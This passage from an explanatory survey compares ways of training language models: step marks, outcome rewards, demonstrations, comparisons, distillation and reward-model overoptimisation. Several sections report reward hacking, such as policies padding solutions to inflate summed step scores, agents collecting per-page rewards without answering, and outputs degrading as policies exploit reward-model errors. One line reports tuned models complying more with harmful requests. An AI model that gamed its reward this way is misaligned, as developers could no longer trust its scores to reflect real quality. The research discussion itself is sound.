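OpenAI's result also does not show whether step marks help when a developer trains a model with reinforcement learning. Lightman and colleagues showed that step marks produce a reward model that is better at choosing among finished answers, but they did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote those answers. A reward model that chooses well may still have faults that a policy learns to exploit during training.

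### Marking errors in ordinary prose

People can also mark errors in essays and factual explanations, even though these don't divide into steps the way algebra does. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had workers mark three kinds of error in short answers to factual questions: irrelevant or repetitive text, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information. Workers rarely agreed on where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on which sentences or clauses contained one. The researchers therefore trained one reward model to score clauses for relevance, another to score sentences for accuracy, and a third to score the whole answer for completeness.

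Marking one answer took about six minutes and cost $1.65. The same group of workers also took about six minutes per question to give preference labels, whereas writing an answer from scratch took about 15. Wu and colleagues conclude that detailed marks cost no more than preferences, which is true per question. But a worker giving preferences compared four answers in all six possible pairs in those six minutes, so detailed marks took four times as long per answer read.

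The detailed labels were easier to learn from. The completeness model predicted human comparisons correctly 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for a reward model trained on overall preferences and 50% for random guessing. Similarly, a comparison of *GDPval* and *MKA* shows that experts agreed far more often on specific criteria than on overall quality.

The benefit to the trained policy was smaller. On 200 test questions, judges found the answers of the policy trained on detailed feedback more complete than those of a policy trained on preferences in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. For overall quality, they preferred the detailed-feedback policy in 30.5% of cases and the other in 24.5%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

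Several rewards can also conflict. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of its source documents, and its answers became 76% longer. A developer who buys detailed marks therefore also has to decide how much each kind of error matters, a judgment the rater makes when giving a preference label.

### Step labels without people

Marking by hand is too slow for most projects, and *Trust but Verify!* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025), a survey of methods for checking model answers, describes several substitutes. The most common is sampling continuations, in which software cuts an answer off after a given step, has a model finish it several times and checks the final results. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step gets a score of 0.75, or simply a pass.

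Labelling steps by sampling continuations requires a verifier for the final result and a lot of computing. For a ten-step answer, sampling eight continuations from each of the first nine steps generates about as much text as writing 36 new answers. Eight samples also give only a rough estimate of how often continuations from a step succeed. If the true success rate is 50%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 18 percentage points.

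The main problem, which more samples wouldn't fix, is that the method measures whether a model reaches the right answer after a step, rather than whether the step is correct. A capable model may correct the false line "From 16:45 to 17:10 is 35 minutes" and still reach 145, so the line gets a good label, while a true line gets a bad label if a weak model fails after it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) found that labels from sampled continuations correlated poorly with human marks, regardless of the number of samples or the model's capability. Letting the reward model correct the labels during training improved its detection of wrong steps by up to 27 percentage points on F1, a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms.

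*AutoPSV* (2024) describes a cheaper method, which trains a reward model on final results and tracks its predicted chance of success after each step. If that chance falls from 0.8 to 0.3 after a step, for example, the method labels that step as the first error. Like the methods that redistribute a single score, it adds no new information about the steps.

An AI judge can mark the steps directly. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to look for the first error in each of 84,098 answers written by a smaller Llama model, on questions from 14 fields including law, history and biology. They checked 90 of the answers by hand and agreed with the judge on 83% of those it had called correct and 70% of those it had faulted. They estimated that about 75% of the whole set was labeled correctly, compared with around 80% of PRM800K, which people had marked.

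The judge did this well only because its instructions defined good and bad steps and included the correct final result. Without this information, agreement fell from 83% to 7% on the answers first labelled correct, and from 70% to 62% on the others. An AI judge's ability to mark steps on problems with known answers is therefore weak evidence that it can do so on unsolved problems.

Zeng and colleagues also found that step-level reward models trained on mathematics transfer poorly to other subjects. When they used each model's scores to weight a vote among 16 answers, the best existing model raised accuracy over an unweighted vote by 4.8 percentage points in mathematics, but by only 0.3 in philosophy and 0.2 in history. A developer working on legal or historical reasoning would therefore get little help from the hundreds of thousands of marks in PRM800K.

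### DeepSeek's objections

DeepSeek tried step rewards early in developing R1, the successor to R1-Zero, and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects unfolded, lists the reasons DeepSeek gave at the time. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned model of step quality also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning the policy learns to raise its score without reasoning better, and the reward model must then be retrained to keep up.

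The first two difficulties grow as models reason at greater length. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how R1-Zero learned to stop partway through an answer, write "wait" and re-examine its work. A false line that the model corrects three lines later does no harm, and trying an approach that fails may be a sensible way to find one that works. Marking only up to the first error would mark such an answer as wrong and miss the correction that follows.

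Bista defines a process reward as the sum of the scores of all the steps, which a model can hack by padding its solutions. If each safe, obvious step scores 0.98, a ten-step solution gets 9.8, and the same solution padded to 40 steps gets 39.2. Multiplying the scores removes this incentive but encourages the model to skip steps or pack several into one line. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) also warns that step feedback can produce long, unnecessary reasoning unless the reward also constrains the answer as a whole.

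DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for getting the right result and formatting its answer correctly. It also skipped supervised fine-tuning, because it suspected that reasoning patterns defined by people would keep the model from finding better ones, a concern that applies to step marks too. During training, the model's average accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is strong evidence that step marks are unnecessary when a verifier can check the result and the model already succeeds some of the time. It doesn't show whether good step marks would have produced the same accuracy with less computing, since DeepSeek published no matched run that used them.

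### What theory says about the difference

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether outcome supervision is harder in principle. They start from a fixed collection of answers, each with only a total reward. From a set of candidate rules for scoring steps, the learner picks the one whose step scores add up most closely to the observed totals. It then uses those scores as if someone had marked each step. The theorem limits how far the resulting estimate of a policy's expected reward can be from the truth:

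$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

- $J(\pi)$ is the true expected reward of policy $\pi$, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the estimate from the fitted step scores.
- $H$ is the number of steps and $n$ the number of scored answers.
- $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate rules, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails.
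- $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes some action in some situation and how often the policy that produced the data did so.
- The sign $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor.

Surprisingly, $C$ depends on how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to make a given move at a single step. Earlier analyses of outcome supervision used the ratio for the whole sequence. If the new policy is twice as likely to make the right move at each of 20 steps, the whole-sequence ratio is $2^{20}$, or about a million, while the single-step ratio can be as low as 2. Step supervision also needs this single-step coverage. Jia and colleagues conclude that any advantage of step marks in practice probably comes from weak algorithms rather than from missing information. The example of 100 choices also supports this conclusion.

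The result is less reassuring for language models because its upper limit on the error grows with $H^{3/2}$, where $H$ is the number of steps. Keeping that limit constant may require $H^3$ times as many answers, which is a million times as many for 100 steps, though real problems may need far fewer.

The other limit concerns what counts as a situation. On a chessboard, many sequences of moves lead to the same position. A language model's situation is all the text so far, so different texts are always different situations. At the last token, the single-step ratio therefore equals the ratio for the whole answer, which is a million again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss token-level training. Step marks face the same coverage problem in the worst case, so the equivalence still holds, but both guarantees are very weak.

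The theorem also assumes that the data already exist, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy has to generate them. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) analyses that case and gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from final rewards under suitable coverage conditions. But it also presents a two-step problem in which outcome supervision needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with $d$, the number of features that determine the reward. With a reward at each step, the number grows only as $d^2$. So some tasks require step feedback, though nobody has shown that ordinary language tasks resemble them.

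Jia and colleagues also prove that rewarding a step for how much it changes the chance of success is safe, but that rewarding it for the chance itself can favour the wrong policy. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success and writes ten lines of filler that leave the chance unchanged. Rewarding the chance itself adds 0.9 for each line, or 9 in all, while rewarding the change adds nothing. Automatic step labels from sampled continuations can be used either way, so a developer who has paid for them can still favour the wrong policy by rewarding the chance itself.

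### Step rewards in 2026

Recent methods mostly take step labels from models and use a verifier to limit the damage from bad ones. *VeriGate* (2026) takes for granted that step feedback is useful and examines how to add it without losing the reliability of a checked result.

In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to write software tests that expose a bug. They label steps automatically by sampling eight continuations and calling a step good if the success rate after it is at least 90% of the rate before it. With eight samples, a drop from four successes to three makes a step bad, so one unlucky continuation can decide the label. They therefore keep an answer for training the reward model only if an AI judge agrees with the label on every step.

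During reinforcement learning, the step scores count only when the finished test exposes the bug and predicts the correct output, so a failed answer can't get a higher reward by looking well reasoned. But the step scores then no longer help to locate the mistake in a failed answer, which was the main thing PRM800K's labels supplied. On 3,341 tasks, the trained model produced a valid bug-exposing test 11.4% of the time, compared with 9.2% for the best earlier method using a model of the same size. Part of that gain may come from a second technique, which trains the model on the correct output whenever it finds a bug but predicts the wrong output.

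Agents, which act over many turns by searching the web or running programs, have more to gain from step feedback because a single final score covers a long series of decisions. But badly chosen step rewards are also more dangerous for agents. Suppose an agent earns 0.1 for each useful page it opens and 1 for a correct answer. Opening three useful pages and answering correctly earns 1.3, but opening twenty and never answering earns 2. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that step rewards are safe only if they always rank an action that leads to the best outcome above a worse one.

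In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) applied step labels to an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. An AI judge marked every step of 31,728 attempts for sound logic and for support in the retrieved documents. The judge kept marking after the first error, because an agent that makes a poor search can recover with a better one. The researchers trained a reward model on these marks, used it to find better and worse next steps, and trained the agent to prefer the better ones.

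Across five sets of questions, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference 34.5% of the time, and 32.7% when Kim and colleagues left out the step-level reward model. An earlier agent trained only on final answers scored 32.0%. It trained on about 170,000 questions, compared with 5,000 for the new agent, although that comparison doesn't include the computation a 32-billion-parameter judge used to read every step of the marked attempts.

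None of these 2026 projects relied on people to mark the steps it trained on. Paying people to mark steps is worthwhile only if the steps matter in a way that the final result doesn't capture. Uesato and colleagues give the examples of a tutor, whose explanation has to be right as well as its answer, and a factual answer that readers can trust only if they can see the sources. They also point out that marking fails when people can't judge the steps. A program can measure the power consumption of a new chip layout, but a person can mark the individual design decisions only if they know enough about chip design to tell which ones were good.

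## When is a demonstration worth more than a score?

An expert who can grade a chip design or a legal memo can often write one too, so a developer who hires that expert must decide whether to ask for demonstrations or comparisons. A demonstration provides a training signal for every token, but it takes longer to produce and shows only one of many acceptable answers, and a model that copies it perfectly does no better than its writer. A comparison of two answers provides at most one bit of information, but it is quicker to make and can reward an answer that the expert could not have written.

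### Timing both on the same passages

In OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, the same labellers wrote summaries and compared model-written ones. The smallest tasks, called leaf tasks, were to summarize a passage of about 600 tokens in at most 128 tokens.

| Minutes per label | Reading the passage | Writing or judging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
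| Single comparison | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Comparison, three per passage | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

In practice, comparisons took only 1.8 minutes each when made in threes. Labellers usually compared every pair among three summaries, so the third verdict often followed from the first two. Three summaries have only six possible orders, so the three verdicts together carry at most $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6 bits. Demonstrations offered no similar time saving. When labellers wrote several summaries of one passage, they wrote much the same thing each time, and the project gave up the practice.

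The project then trained versions of a 6-billion-parameter model on a quarter, half and all of about 20,000 demonstrations. It gave the quarter and half versions a round of reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on about as many comparisons as there had been demonstrations. The hours below are based on 6.5 minutes per demonstration and 1.8 minutes per comparison.

| Human labels | Labeller hours | Quality of summaries |
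|---|---|---|
| 5,000 demonstrations + 5,000 comparisons | 692 | About equal to 10,000 demonstrations |
| 10,000 demonstrations | 1,083 | |
| 10,000 demonstrations + 10,000 comparisons | 1,383 | Clearly better than 20,000 demonstrations |
| 20,000 demonstrations | 2,167 | |

Comparisons and demonstrations were about equally useful per label between 5,000 and 10,000 demonstrations, and comparisons were far more useful after that. Comparisons were more useful per hour of human time throughout. Once the model had learned from 10,000 demonstrations, 300 hours of making comparisons improved it more than 1,083 hours of writing more demonstrations.

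The paper notes that comparisons worked better than demonstrations, although each comparison supplied less than 1 bit of information and a demonstration potentially thousands. Much of the information in a demonstration concerns phrasing, as the 13-parameter experiment suggested. The first few thousand summaries had probably taught the model what a summary looks like, while the comparisons addressed faults it still had.

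Judging a summary instead of writing one saves a smaller share of the labeller's time when there is more to read. A labeller took over 12 hours to read a whole novel and a little over one hour to summarise it, so judging would save at most about 8% of the time.

The claim that comparisons can make a model better than its judges has weaker support in book summarization. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, but its average score was well below that of the human-written summaries. A model from an earlier OpenAI project did beat human-written summaries of Reddit posts, but those summaries came from Reddit itself and were often poor.

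### The mixture behind InstructGPT

OpenAI used both kinds of label for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. A team of 40 contractors supplied demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and supervised fine-tuning on these produced a first model.
2. The contractors ranked model answers to about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model.
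3. Reinforcement learning against that reward model used 31,000 prompts without human labels.

Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. A comparison with a model of the same size trained only on the demonstrations better shows what the rankings added, and there labellers preferred InstructGPT 73.4% of the time. Since InstructGPT was trained on both demonstrations and rankings, this result shows that adding rankings helped, but it doesn't show that ranking answers was a better use of the contractors' hours than writing demonstrations.

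Most of the ranked answers came from models already trained on demonstrations. The reward model would have learned less from rankings of GPT-3's raw answers, because many of those answers didn't follow the instruction at all.

### Starting from a pass rate near zero

The gradients show why demonstrations usually come first. Suppose a prompt has one right answer, $y^*$, which the model writes with probability $p$. With a reward of 1 for a pass, the expected reward is $p$. The average push from reinforcement learning, and the push from a demonstration of $y^*$, are

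$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p\,\nabla_\theta \log p \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla_\theta \log p.$$

If a demonstration is sampled from the model's own distribution of passing answers, its expected update points in the same direction as the one from a pass/fail score but is $1/p$ times as large, where $p$ is the model's pass rate. The factor is 2 at a pass rate of one half and 100,000 at a pass rate of 1 in 100,000. At the lower rate, raising the learning rate can't make up the difference because almost every batch contains no passing answer to learn from.

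Until a model succeeds some of the time, a few demonstrations may be worth more than any number of scores a developer could afford. DeepSeek could train R1-Zero without demonstrations because the starting model already solved some of the training problems.

Missing facts are harder to teach with scores. A model that has never seen a company's internal documents can only guess at their contents, however large it is. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article, describes training Qwen3-8B directly on such documents. The model's test result on questions about them rose from 18% to 43%. Scores alone could have taught the model these facts only if it had happened to guess them.

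### Copying text the model would not write

A demonstration shows only the situations that a competent writer gets into. When the model writes for itself, it has to continue from its own text, mistakes included. If it has a 1% chance on each line of making a mistake that the writer never makes, then 63% of the time it will have made at least one such mistake after 100 lines, and the demonstrations contain no examples of how to recover.

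A model may also copy the wrong features of a demonstration. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of different strengths on the same long worked solutions to mathematics problems. Strong models picked up habits such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach, and improved in other subjects too. Weak models improved little or got worse, and mostly learned to write at length.

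Poor solutions hurt strong models too. After training on lower-quality solutions, a 14-billion-parameter model's score on a coding test fell from 37.5% to 20.4%. Training on verified long solutions raised it to 55.1%.

Copying demonstrations also narrows the range of methods a model learns. The demonstration for the train question counted forward through 15:00 and 17:00, while answer B subtracted one time from the other. A verifier rewards both. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves, for an idealised model trained to convergence, that supervised fine-tuning keeps only the strategies in the demonstrations, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works.

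### Do models generalise less from demonstrations?

In 2025 many researchers summed up the difference between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the comparisons behind this slogan were fair. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on mathematics and twelve other reasoning tasks. RL raised the average score on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem matched RL in mathematics but did worse on the other tasks.

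Reinforcement learning had used eight attempts at each problem, but supervised fine-tuning had used only one solution, so Hou and colleagues enlarged the supervised set. With 39,000 solutions, equal to the number of correct attempts in the reinforcement learning run, supervised fine-tuning nearly matched reinforcement learning on the other tasks. With 138,000, equal to the number of all attempts, including the wrong ones, it performed equally well.

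The source of the solutions also mattered. Solutions from a version of the same model that had already been through reinforcement learning were more useful for training than those from the stronger Qwen3-14B. Training on a full-size 90:10 mixture of the two worked better than reinforcement learning.

This is good evidence against the slogan, but it is little help to a developer who must pay people for demonstrations. People would need about 15,000 hours to write 138,000 demonstrations if each took 6.5 minutes, the time needed for a short book summary. The best demonstrations here also came from a model trained with reinforcement learning.

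Some of the original gap also looks like a formatting problem. After training on Qwen3-14B's solutions, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where guessing among ten options would score about 10%. A score so far below chance suggests the model often failed to give its answer in the expected format.

Ren and colleagues found that models can benefit from seeing the same demonstrations many times, which is more useful for a buyer to know. With the number and size of updates held fixed, training on 2,500 solutions eight times beat training on 20,000 once, by 61.7% to 48.0% on competition mathematics and 59.9% to 46.8% on graduate-level science. Results outside mathematics often dipped early in training and recovered later, so a short run can make imitation look worse than it is. Training also made the models less safe, as they more often complied with harmful requests after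 reasoning, for instance, that the purpose was educational.

### Do they forget more?

Training on a new task can damage old skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry or using software tools, with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, and tried dozens of settings for each method. As the new skill improved, scores on unrelated tests hardly changed under reinforcement learning but fell under supervised fine-tuning, most steeply in the mathematics runs.

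They explain the difference by how far training moves the model's answers on the new task, measured as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. In a small image-recognition experiment, a network was shown a digit and had to name any even digit if it was even, or any odd digit if it was odd. Suppose the network sees a 4 and already tends to answer 8. Reinforcement learning rewards that answer, so the network has to change little, while training on a demonstration with the answer 2 forces a larger shift.

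When Shenfeld and colleagues chose correct labels as close as possible to the network's existing answers, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Where the text comes from therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with language models, and found that regenerating the data with the current model at the start of each pass might be enough to limit forgetting.

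In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) dispute this. They reran several published comparisons and found that much of the forgetting came from the training settings. On a tool-use task, using a lower learning rate and smaller batches for supervised fine-tuning reduced the gain in new skill by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points of old skill. In another case, a retuned supervised run matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

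Their result is a serious problem for any study that chose its settings based only on performance on the new task. It explains less of what Shenfeld and colleagues found, because they compared the best trade-offs across many settings.

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its old skill even though its outputs had moved further from the original, the opposite of what the KL explanation predicts. Reinforcement learning causes forgetting too. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked mathematics problems from the training set and found that the chance of solving one within 32 attempts fell during training. InstructGPT got worse at reading comprehension and translation during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI largely reversed the decline by mixing in ordinary pretraining text.

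### A stronger model that grades every token

On-policy distillation keeps the dense targets of a demonstration but applies them to text that the learner wrote. The learner, called the student, answers a prompt. A stronger model, the teacher, reads the answer and reports how probable it would have found each token. The advantage of token $t$, as *Muted Distillation* (2026) writes it, is

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

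where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. It is positive where the teacher finds the token more likely than the student does. Training minimises the opposite quantity, added up over the tokens and averaged over the student's own answers:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})}\right].$$

This loss, the reverse KL divergence, is zero when the two models agree everywhere.

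In the wrong answer to the train question, suppose the student gives "35" a probability of 0.30 after "From 16:45 to 17:10 is", and the teacher gives it 0.01. The advantage is $\ln(0.01/0.30)$, or about −3.4. After "120 + 35 =", both models give "155" a high probability, so its advantage is near zero. This penalizes the false step but not the correct addition that follows, without anyone marking either.

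In a real example from Thinking Machines Lab, a small model treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalised the tokens that began the misguided phrases but barely penalised the wrong final answer.

Grading takes little compute because the teacher processes the answer in one pass instead of generating its own text token by token. The teacher can also grade an unfinished answer. According to *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026), the most common version compares the models at each position only on the token the student wrote, because comparing them on the whole vocabulary takes a lot of compute.

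Alibaba's Qwen team reported the following results, which Thinking Machines Lab reproduces. Both later methods started from a model trained to imitate a teacher's answers.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond (science) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Imitation, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

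Thinking Machines Lab tested on-policy distillation on a model that had been trained to imitate solutions to 400,000 prompts and scored 60% on AIME. About 150 updates raised the score to 70%. By extrapolation, imitation alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%, and 9 to 30 times as much computing as distillation, depending on whether the teacher's solutions already existed.

Another experiment compared the method with reinforcement learning more directly. The laboratory trained a model by reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched the teacher in 7 to 10 times fewer updates, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less computing. These savings leave out the reinforcement learning run that produced the teacher, and some such run is still needed to find a good strategy before another model can copy it.

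The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. Training on company documents cut Qwen3-8B's score for following instructions from 85% to 45%. When ordinary chat data was mixed in, the score fell only to 79%, and distillation from the original model then raised it to 83%. The model kept its new knowledge, scoring 41% on the document questions.

By 2026 the method was common. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers had reported using it or a similar method. LMSYS (2026) used it on a single machine with eight GPUs to pass on a teacher model's shorter reasoning, without any reward for the task itself.

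The main limit is that a better teacher must already be available. Thinking Machines Lab calls the reward "unhackable" because a low loss always means behaviour that is likely under the teacher. That behaviour includes the teacher's mistakes and biases, which the student learns just as readily. The student also needs some chance of writing what the teacher would write, which is why these experiments began with imitation.

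*On Policy Distillation* (jianyuh, 2026) relays a finding that the token-by-token estimate is also brittle on long tasks. One plausible reason is that thousands of tokens into a confused attempt, the teacher is working from text it would never have written, so its probabilities are a poor guide to what should come next.

### When no better teacher exists

A model can be its own teacher if the teaching copy sees something that the student did not. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, let a model answer a question, then put feedback on that answer into its prompt and recompute the probability of every token it had written. The advantage has the same form as before:

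$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $f$ is the feedback. In one example, the model wrote a Python function that returned the numbers from 1 to $n$. The feedback was "Don't include n." With that sentence in view, the model's disagreement with its first attempt was concentrated on the few tokens that set the end of the range.

On competitive programming problems, with error messages and failed tests as feedback, the method raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 27.9% to 48.8%. GRPO, which used only the scores, reached 41.2% and needed four times as many answers to do so. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the token advantages into one number per answer, the method still beat GRPO, so part of the benefit comes from the extra information and part from identifying more precisely which tokens were at fault.

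The method also works before the model's first success, when a pass-or-fail score gives it nothing to learn from. On problems that the starting model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts, the method found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling. But it relies on the model's ability to identify its own mistakes, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter model it did worse than GRPO.

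Human feedback can also be a demonstration. In self-distillation fine-tuning, a copy of the model acts as the teacher and receives the demonstration, while the student generates its own answer without it. The teacher scores the student's tokens, so the student can learn the content of the demonstration while keeping more of its own wording.

Joshi and colleagues compared self-distillation with carefully tuned supervised fine-tuning. The two did about equally well on science questions and tool use. Self-distillation, which takes more computing, did better only on bar exam questions, where it gained 26.7 percentage points and lost 5.4 on older skills, while supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9.

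*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) found that showing the teacher a reference solution lowered the probability of almost every token, even in entirely correct answers, because the reference was worded differently. Critiques that followed the answer step by step worked much better. They strengthened the correct steps and weakened the wrong ones, much as a process reward model would, without training one. If the same holds for critiques that people write, a labeller who explains in a sentence where an answer went wrong could teach the model more than one who writes a whole solution.

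## How well can a learned or AI judge stand in for people?

Whether people rank answers, mark steps or write critiques, they can judge only a small share of what a language model generates during training. Developers therefore collect labels once, fit a reward model to them and use it to score millions of answers. The language model then learns to produce answers that score highly, but the scores are predictions of what people would have said and can be wrong.

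### A thousandfold saving

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. People watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds and usually took three to five seconds to pick the better one. A reward model trained to predict these choices supplied the reward, while people kept comparing clips of the program's latest behaviour.

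On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning with the true reward. On seven Atari games, programs trained with 5,500 comparisons learned a good deal on most games and matched ordinary training on some, but they never got past the first level of Qbert. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, people taught a simulated robot to do backflips, which would be hard to specify with a hand-written reward. People judged less than 1% of the programs' behaviour, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that the method reduced the human feedback needed about a thousandfold.

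The labels for an Atari run cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25. Each label cost less than a cent, compared with $1 to $10 for a text label in 2026, mainly because a two-second clip takes little time to judge.

OpenAI later used the same approach for text. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, which took labellers thousands of hours. The reward model then scored a million summaries during reinforcement learning, about 15 for every human label. In 61% of comparisons, labellers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to those written by Reddit users. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the users' summaries.

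Each doubling of the number of labels, from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, made the reward model about 1.1 percentage points more accurate. At that rate, another five points would take about 23 times as many labels. Doubling the size of the reward model added 1.8 points without any new labels.

### Where the prediction fails

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how hard they could train a policy to raise the reward model's score before its summaries got worse. They trained several policies to different degrees against an early version of the reward model and asked labellers to compare the results with the Reddit users' summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but harder training made them worse even though the reward model predicted further gains. Eventually, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

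Measuring this over-optimisation precisely would take a huge number of human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained policies against the smaller models and used the gold model to check how much the policies had really improved.

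Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy, a measure of how far training has moved the model. For reinforcement learning, the true reward relative to the starting policy followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how steeply reward rises with distance, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward model's errors cancel the gains. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the reward is $\beta d^*$. The reward falls back to its starting level at about 2.7 times $d^*$.

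Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.4. The true reward peaks at 1.8 at a distance of 4.5, and the gain is gone by a distance of 12.2. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and almost the same $\alpha$. If $\beta$ falls to 0.3, the true reward peaks at 3.1 at a distance of 10.3, so a modest improvement in the reward model allows much more training.

Some methods train the policy directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

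One kind of error in a reward model's score is random and unrelated to an answer's true quality. The answers with the highest scores tend to be both good and overrated, so part of the apparent gain is false. If quality and error both follow bell curves, and the error has a quarter of the variance of quality, 80% of any gain in score is real on average. Under these assumptions, true quality still tends to rise with the score.

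Since true quality did fall, there must be another cause. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may favour length without limit, and the policy will move towards answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

The gold model is itself a stand-in for people, and the experiment leaves out any difference between the labels people give and what they want. The overall pattern of gains followed by losses is still credible because Stiennon and colleagues found it with human labellers.

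### How many labels, and how fresh?

Gao and colleagues found that reward models of any size barely did better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training the reward model on the same labels four times instead of once didn't change the trained policy's true reward, but using four times as many labels raised it substantially. They found no simple formula for the effect of the number of labels.

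Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The idea comes from picking the best of many random draws. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $n$ answers is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above the average, which grows very slowly with $n$. Labels limit how many answers the developer can tell apart, and $K$ limits how strongly the policy can favour the best ones.

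A test of the label half of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A reward model trained on those comparisons then chose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each new prompt. A curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best true reward, far more than curves based on $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted about equally well.

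If the gain is exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 50,000 labels to 500,000 raises it by only 10%, and cutting 500,000 labels to 250,000 lowers it by less than 3%. This supports sceptics who think AI companies could spend much less on human data without slowing down much. But the experiment used one fixed starting policy and one mixture of prompts, so it doesn't measure what developers would lose by giving up labels in a new subject or on a newer model's answers.

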